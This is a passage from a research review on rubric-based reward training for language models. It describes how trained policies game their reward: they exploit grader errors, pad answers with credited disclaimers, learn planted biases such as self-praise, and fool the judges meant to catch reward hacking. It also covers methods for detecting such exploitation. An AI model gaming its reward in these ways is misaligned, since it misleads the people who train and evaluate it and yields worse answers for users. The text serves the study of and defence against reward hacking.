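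The story model's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every frontier model in the comparison, but its average sentence length also rose from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Li and colleagues added a second reward, in which a program compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human text. With both rewards, the average fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

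## The case that rubric scores rise while answers get worse

The rubric score of Li and colleagues' story model nearly tripled while its sentences doubled in length, a change the score alone would not have revealed. Sceptics expect such problems whenever a model trains against a rubric for long enough, because the score is only a proxy for quality and the optimiser raises it by any means that work, whether or not the answers improve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on preference reward models, in which true quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They found the same pattern with rubrics.

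A score can rise without better answers for two reasons. The first is grader error, where the grader credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet. In the sodium bicarbonate example, a grader might credit an answer with explaining why the first correction is partial when the answer only advises caution. A better grader would fix this. The second is an incomplete rubric, which can make the score too high even when the grader judges every criterion correctly. Suppose answer B, which met every criterion, also claimed that the patient needed no further blood tests. That advice would be dangerous, but no criterion penalises it, so a perfect grader would still give the answer 22/22.

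### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure the two causes separately. They work at Scale AI, whose business benefits from evidence of flaws in model-written rubrics. But the results also count against the method that Scale promoted in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Gunjal worked on both papers.

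They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and another used a stronger and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so if the training grader's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the cause is the grader, not the rubric.

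To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models accept the first, all three reject the second, and two of the three reject the third. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%, because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three models reject it. With a majority vote, the rate would be 50%.

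The table shows the results, along with how each grader compared with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers.

| Grader | Field | Agreement with panel | Verdicts wrongly giving credit | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
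| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates of 39% and 63% aren't evidence of exploitation on their own, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint. Some criteria therefore flip from rejected to accepted by chance, and a careless grader produces many such flips. The rise in the rate is more informative, although it could also mean that genuine improvements were running out. The scores suggest that errors were accumulating as well. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, in larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

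Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. They report that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, grader error wasted more than half of the training and undid a little of the progress, but the policy still ended better than it started.

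Yang and colleagues, also at Scale, saw a larger decline. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the 8B policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the score from Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were in the policy's favour. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every science answer also hit the length limit, so some of the fall may be due to answers being cut off.

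The choice of grader also matters outside RubricHub. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different graders, and the resulting scores varied substantially.

It's less clear that much exploitation remains when the grader is strong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel models had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored about the same as the panel models, at 80.2 and 80.1. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the experts might well agree with either one, so the 15–28% exploitation rates for the strong grader could include many cases where the panel was wrong.

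### The errors that graders make

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented but use criteria from the sodium bicarbonate rubric.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
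|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Writes out the arithmetic, then gives the reduced dose | Calculates 780 mEq and stops |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Explains why the first correction is only partial | Recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason |
| Accepts a related statement in place of the specific one | 29.4% | Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Says that base deficit is a measure of acid–base balance |

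In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the criterion had two conditions and the answer met only one. The grading prompt had told the graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. This is a problem for Surge's advice to keep a whole recommendation in one criterion, because doing so creates the kind of compound criterion that graders most often get wrong.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with language models. The way the errors were described may also have contributed to the similarity. GPT-5.4, which belonged to the panel, was instructed to assume that the training grader had been fooled and not to mention the subject matter. Descriptions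 written under those rules might look alike regardless of what the grader did.

### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors a grader will make, so it's hard to say when the policy has found one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding an error of their own. They work at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities. In their system, called CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades the answer against the rubric, and another looks for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

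reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The clean reward is the rubric score. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues tested planted biases toward four features: particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with constraints. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. For example, it learned to repeat the word "empower" on VerInstruct and to end with a phrase like "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. It didn't learn the friendly closing on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there by chance.

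The table shows the six runs. IFBench, which measures instruction following, is the test for policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench is the test for the others. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

| Training data | Feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score |
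|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All six policies did worse than the ones trained without the bias, and four did worse than the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear and hurt performance the most on both tests.

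The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Within each dataset, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios. This fits how GRPO works, since reinforcing good answers also reinforces harmless habits that often appear in them. But there were only six runs, and the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the rigid format on VerInstruct and the particular words on HealthBench had similar ratios but began to be exploited 210 steps apart.

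Once the policy began exploiting a bias, the share of answers showing the corresponding feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The rigid format spread much more slowly, which may have been because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

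The planted bonus is large, since a single word can earn half as much as a perfect rubric score. Real grader biases are probably subtler. On HealthBench, the model began exploiting particular words at step 91 with a bonus of 0.5. Reducing the bonus to 0.3 delayed this to step 133, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 brought it forward to step 70. Smaller biases may therefore take longer to be exploited, but the experiment doesn't show whether very small ones ever would be.

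### Detecting exploitation during training

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test detectors, because they know roughly when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log to find this point. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common the change is at various steps, and then narrows down when exploitation began.

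The agent detected exploitation in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. When the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, ran in Claude Code, a general coding tool, its estimate was off by 33 steps. Simple monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps missed the exploitation in all three HealthBench runs, and giving them the scores didn't help. A shortcut such as a friendly closing looks harmless in any single answer, so a detector has to track whether it becomes more common.

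Every run in this test contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues had two runs without exploitation but didn't use them to check. The planted features were also all easy to see in the text, and a detector might have more trouble with a policy that had learned to imply things without stating them.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a second model at all. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

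gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 when the policy sees the rubric and 0.4 when it doesn't. The gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if it could read the rubric.

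In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, about when the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score gave no reason to stop. In the medical runs with the weak grader, across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak. The gap therefore works as a signal for when to stop, though ignoring it made little difference in these runs.

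In the same experiment, the policy trained with the weak grader learned little of the rubric. The panel never scored it above 0.38 in medicine without the rubric in its prompt, whereas even the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric.

The gap measures only how closely the policy follows its rubric, so it can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet that run produced the most striking evidence of answers getting worse.

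### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The training grader played no part in either comparison, so its errors can't explain the difference.

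The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table shows the ratings for these prompts and for HealthBench.

| Quality | RubricHub prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
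| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the RubricHub prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The changes on HealthBench were mostly in the same direction but much smaller. The panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the 718 HealthBench prompts where both comparisons produced a majority winner.

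Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewards the absence of errors or other unwanted material. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, wander or repeat itself. The sodium bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. The only fault it lists is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, which a policy can avoid by adding a sentence.

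During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which the policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements rose less, from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Models wrote the RubricHub rubrics, but experts also appear to reward presence more than absence, though to a lesser degree. In the HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, 76.1% of the weight rewards presence and 22.5% rewards absence. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on the physicians' rubrics, so they haven't shown that the answers would get worse in the same way.

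### Doubts about the referees

No human experts compared the original and trained answers. The expert check described earlier covered only verdicts on single criteria. Language models working without a rubric judged the trained answers to be worse, and advocates of rubrics distrust this kind of holistic judgement.

The judges also had more guidance than the term "rubric-free" suggests. Their prompt listed five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to score a long answer with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The factual correctness scale counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two wrong claims, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. An answer with two wrong claims out of 20 would therefore get about a 5, while an answer with the same error rate and 50 claims would get a 1. During training, answers that met more presence criteria also contained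 more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong showed almost no correlation with the criteria met (−0.01). So the fall in factual correctness may largely reflect longer answers rather than a less accurate policy, though a patient could still be worse off with five wrong claims than with two.

Judge models used as a check can also overrate the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which the policy learned to fool the stronger judge meant to expose reward hacking, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. In CHERRL, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without the bias (10.5 against 8.5), even though it was much worse at following instructions.

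Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria.

### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides some of the missing experiments, with three training runs per setting. The work was done during an internship at ByteDance, which develops its own language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade its answers. On HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both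 of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. A judge from the same model family as the training grader recorded a drop of only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. After training, that judge also credited many more criteria that DeepSeek rejected, so grader error probably contributed to the decline here.

The researchers mainly blame the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with points from easier criteria, as answer C does in the sodium bicarbonate example. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

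They then trained new policies with one change at a time. The physicians' criteria gave these scores:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Standard weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating (implicit aggregation) | 36.7 |
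| Weighted sum, plus one general criterion | 34.2 |
| Implicit aggregation, plus the general criterion | 44.1 |

Changing how the reward combines the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the loss. The results suggest that missing criteria contributed too, although the researchers say that the medical criteria "are not to blame". Adding a general criterion, which requires the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did. This criterion resembles the universal requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added after their policy began writing overviews. The researchers caution that it covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on that test was likely. Even with both changes, the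 score stayed 10 points below the untrained model's.

Answers don't always get worse. When the same researchers trained policies on creative and practical writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair where they reached a clear verdict. Bansal and colleagues also found small improvements with judges that didn't see the rubric, though the rubric supplied less than half of the training reward.

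In science, the two judges disagreed. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answer in about 99% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in about 90%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek's choices suggest that the extra material outweighed the added length in its judgments.

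## Does the advantage over preference reward models hold up?

Judges can disagree about whether rubric training has helped, so any claim that rubrics train models better than preference reward models do depends on how researchers test the answers. It depends just as much on which baseline they compare the rubrics with.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the source of the reward and keeps the prompts, policy and training method the same. It needs a strong preference reward model, because a weak one is easy to beat. It also needs a test that uses neither rubrics nor the grader from training. Otherwise the policy may score well because it has learned to satisfy lists of criteria or to produce what that grader accepts.

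Three studies from 2026 add to the two from July 2025. The three share four authors, mostly at American universities, so they aren't independent of one another. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used preference data to train a model that writes rubrics and a judge that applies them, together called Rubric-RM. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternated between improving the writer and the judge to produce Rubric-ARM. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to score one answer at a time.

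| Study | Training | Does only the reward differ? | Preference reward models | Tests that don't grade by rubric | Result for rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GRPO | Yes | None | GPQA-Diamond | Beat holistic judges |
| Viswanathan and colleagues (RLCF) | DPO | Yes | Skywork, ArmoRM | IFEval, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval | Ahead on IFEval, behind Skywork on the others |
| Liu and colleagues (Rubric-RM) | DPO | Unclear, baseline scores copied | Skywork, ArmoRM | IFEval, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval | Ahead on IFEval, mixed on the others |
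| Xu and colleagues (Rubric-ARM) | DPO | Unclear, baseline scores copied | Skywork, ArmoRM | IFEval, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval | Ahead on all three |
| Xu and colleagues (Rubric-ARM) | GRPO | Yes | None | IFEval, AlpacaEval | Beat a judge that reasons in writing |
| Jiang and colleagues (Rubric-ARROW) | GRPO | Yes | Skywork | IFEval, AlpacaEval | Ahead on IFEval, and on AlpacaEval after correcting for length |

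RLCF and Rubric-ARROW come closest to meeting all the conditions. But every comparison in the table with a preference reward model trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and none had people rate the answers. The results could differ for a larger or newer policy. The Skywork model also dates from 2024, and its developers released a stronger version in July 2025, ten months before Rubric-ARROW appeared.

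### Turning preferences into rubrics

Liu and colleagues started with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better. Most of the pairs came from public preference datasets, including the one used to train the Skywork reward models. For medicine and science, they had several open models answer each question, ranked the answers with two preference reward models, and paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked.

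GPT-4.1-mini is given the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes a rubric that explains the preference. The rubric contains hard rules, which are requirements stated in the prompt, such as a length limit, and principles, which are general qualities that the better answer has and the worse one lacks. The model is instructed not to mention specific facts, names or numbers in the principles, so it has to turn each observation about the two answers into a general statement about good writing or reasoning.

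This makes the rubrics very different from those of Gunjal and colleagues. The rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question couldn't include the 150 mEq dose, because the user didn't state it. At most, a principle could require a safe and accurate dose, and the judge would have to know what that dose is.

Liu and colleagues then test each rubric with a second model call. This judge sees the prompt, both answers and the rubric, but not the label, and picks the better answer. If it picks the wrong one, they discard the rubric. When a prompt has more than two ranked answers, the judge has to get at least half of the possible pairs right, and only the pairs it gets right stay in the dataset.

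The filter removes misleading rubrics more reliably than useless ones. With a single pair, a judge that guesses will pick the better answer half the time. When the better answer is obvious, the judge will pick it even if the rubric adds nothing.

Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B on the remaining data, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to compare two answers using the rubric, explain its reasoning and choose one. In the training examples, they instruct this judge to begin with the most objective requirement, which they call the gatekeeper. In one example, a user wants a character described in fewer than two paragraphs, and the judge rejects a longer answer for breaking this limit. An answer that fails the gatekeeper can't easily make up for it on other requirements, as it could under a weighted sum. But this mainly helps with requirements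 that the user has spelled out, and wouldn't necessarily catch an error such as a wrong dose.

Rubric-RM therefore learns from the same kind of data as a preference reward model. The experiments test whether putting preferences into words before applying them helps, not whether rubrics can replace preference data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may inherit biases from the data and models behind them. For example, if the reward models that ranked the medical answers favoured longer ones, GPT-4.1-mini would have had to generate a principle that justified the extra length.

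### How well rubric models predict preferences

Liu and colleagues tested Rubric-RM on ten sets of answer pairs, mostly about chat and instruction following. It picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for the best competitor of similar size, a 7B version of RM-R1. A 4B version of Rubric-RM scored 68.4%. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, so most of the improvement came from the training.

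The competitors of similar size had learned to judge pairs of answers, but unlike ordinary preference reward models, they reasoned in writing before choosing. *CDRRM* lists one of them, RM-R1, as a rubric-based model. The 8.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how rubrics compare with ordinary preference reward models. Liu and colleagues also used only the two chat categories of RewardBench, leaving out safety and reasoning.

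*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. The team, which includes Alibaba researchers, tested these models as baselines for its own method, STEP-GRM. RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, checks whether a model can recognise better content when the answers vary in style.

| Model | Type | RewardBench, difficult chat | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench, overall | RM-Bench, overall |
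|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Preference reward model | 91.4 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Preference reward model | 76.8 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 67.7 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | Rubric | 76.2 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | Rubric | 81.0 | 59.3 | 78.3 | 66.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW, 8B | Rubric | 81.1 | 63.8 | 78.6 | 69.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Rubric | 84.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Rubric-RM and its two successors, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW, score 8 to 12 points lower on RewardBench than ArmoRM, a preference reward model of about the same size. The gap is largest on reasoning for Rubric-RM, which scored 78.4 to ArmoRM's 97.3, and on safety for its successors. On RM-Bench, rubric and preference reward models score nearly the same, except for STEP-GRM, which is clearly ahead.

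*CDRRM* suggests that style matters so much because preference reward models often favor the more polished answer even when it is worse. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better answer also has the more polished style, and a hard part, where the worse answer does. An 8B Skywork model was right 89.0% of the time on the easy part and 46.6% on the hard part, where it therefore picked the more polished answer slightly more often than the better one. A 70B preference reward model had a similar gap, at 91.8% and 44.8%. The 8B version of CDRRM scored 90.0% and 81.0%.

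This is the clearest evidence that rubrics can reduce a known weakness of preference reward models, but rubrics may not explain most of the improvement. In the same comparison, BR-RM, an 8B model that writes its reasoning without a rubric, scored 76.1% on the hard part. A separate survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also reports that on some reasoning tasks, reward models that write an evaluation tend to beat those that output only a score, even when both start from the same base model. CDRRM's rubric writer also has an advantage because it sees both answers before choosing the criteria.

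### Policies trained on Rubric-RM's choices

Liu and colleagues then used Rubric-RM to choose between pairs of answers for DPO. They took the scores for Skywork, ArmoRM and RLCF from the study by Viswanathan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues later did the same. The table shows the policies' scores after one round of DPO.

| Reward | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
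|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 42.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 83.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 | 45.7 |

Rubric-RM avoids RLCF's large loss to Skywork on AlpacaEval. But its lead over Skywork on ordinary requests depends on which scores go into the average. Liu and colleagues average four scores, including the style-controlled ones, and get 48.6 for Rubric-RM and 47.9 for Skywork. Chen, Zhao and colleagues leave out the style-controlled scores and get 47.1 for both.

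Small differences in this table are also hard to trust because the scores come from different research groups. When Liu and colleagues ran InFoBench on the policy that Viswanathan and colleagues had released, they got 81.5 instead of the published 84.1. The untrained model scored 76.0 instead of 78.1. Both gaps are larger than the 1.0-point difference between Rubric-RM and Skywork. Differences in training data or settings could add to this variation.

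Rubric-ARM's lead is larger, at up to 9.2 points on style-controlled Arena-Hard. Xu and colleagues kept only pairs for which the judge chose the same answer in either order, a sensible filter that probably contributed to the result. Their best average on the last four columns, 53.4, comes from several rounds of DPO with new answers each time, while the copied Skywork result comes from only one round.

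### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

In Rubric-RM, the writer and the judge each learn to imitate examples. Nobody checks whether the writer's rubrics actually help this particular judge. Xu and colleagues start with the same kind of imitation and then add reinforcement learning, alternating between two phases:

1. They freeze the writer and train the judge, which earns a reward when it picks the answer that the dataset marks as better. It also earns a smaller reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
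2. They freeze the judge and train the writer, which earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right answer and 0 if not.

Training the rubric writer and the judge at once would be unstable, because each would have to adapt while the other kept changing. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge should be trained first, since a poor judge would give the writer mostly noise to learn from. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on the ten sets from 74.8% to 72.4%, which was still above Rubric-RM's 70.1%.

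The writer gets its reward even if the criteria aren't the real reasons for the preference. The judge could also choose an answer first and then mark the criteria to match. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a rubric model on its final choices alone. The accuracy of its choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. To fix this, they trained a separate small model to judge one criterion at a time, without seeing the rest of the rubric or the final choice, and rewarded the main model for agreeing with it. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised the accuracy of the verdicts to 65.8%. They didn't measure Rubric-ARM in this way, but its training also depends mainly on final choices.

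*CDRRM* removed up to three criteria from rubrics written in the usual way, by prompting a model directly, and retrained the judge. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the rubrics are redundant, but we would also expect this result if the judge relied more on its own impression than on the criteria.

This may not matter much to a developer who only wants a good reward. But it weakens the argument that rubrics make rewards easier to diagnose, because the verdicts a developer reads may have had little influence on the choice.

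### The closest thing to a fair test

Comparing answers in pairs is awkward for GRPO, which needs a score for every answer in a group. When Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM with an online method, they compared each new answer with the policy's most likely answer, in both orders. They gave each new answer a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, so many answers will tie.

Jiang and colleagues instead built Rubric-ARROW to score each answer separately. Its formula is the usual weighted average, but each yes/no verdict becomes a number between −1 and 1:

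criterion score = probability that the judge says yes − probability that it says no

If the judge is 95% sure that one answer meets a criterion and 60% sure that another does, a yes/no verdict would credit both equally. Here the scores reflect the judge's confidence, so they are 0.90 and 0.20. On pairs of answers from InFoBench, yes/no scoring produced 140 ties, and the probabilities broke 98 of them correctly, compared with 63 for random tie-breaking. On IFBench they broke 68 of 115 correctly, only one more than random tie-breaking, so the judge's confidence isn't always informative.

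Preference data provides the training signal here too. The judge scores both answers in a pair several times, and earns a reward each time it scores the preferred answer above the other answer's average or the other answer below the preferred answer's average. The rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric puts the two answers in the right order, with an adjustment that discourages long or repetitive rubrics.

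Jiang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the same 7B policy with several rewards. The IFEval column shows the average of that benchmark's four scores, and the last column weights IFEval and AlpacaEval equally.

| Reward | Type | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RIFL | Rubric | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
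| Skywork | Preference reward model | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-R1 | Judge that reasons in writing | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW, imitation only | Rubric | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW, full training | Rubric | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARROW scores 2.8 points higher than the one trained with Skywork on IFEval and 3.7 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Their ordinary AlpacaEval scores are almost the same, which suggests that the Rubric-ARROW policy won about as often with shorter answers. Neither benchmark grades by rubric, so this result is the best evidence so far that a rubric reward can train a better policy than a preference reward model.

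The other rows show that using a rubric isn't enough. RIFL, the method that He and colleagues introduced with AdvancedIF, did worse than Skywork on average. Without its reinforcement learning on preference data, Rubric-ARROW beat Skywork by only 0.6 points, so most of its advantage came from that training.

Rubric-ARM's published scores would average about 65.7 on the same scale, slightly above Rubric-ARROW's. Its AlpacaEval win rate falls from 56.2% to 44.8% after correcting for length, which puts it below Skywork's. Jiang and colleagues didn't include Rubric-ARM in this comparison, but the two studies report identical scores for the untrained model and for RM-R1, so comparing their results is probably reasonable.

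Training with Skywork also gave better results here than in the DPO experiments, where its AlpacaEval scores were 44.8 and 41.5. Changing the training method improved Skywork's results by about as much as changing the reward did in this table. Comparisons that use only DPO may therefore understate what a preference reward model can do.

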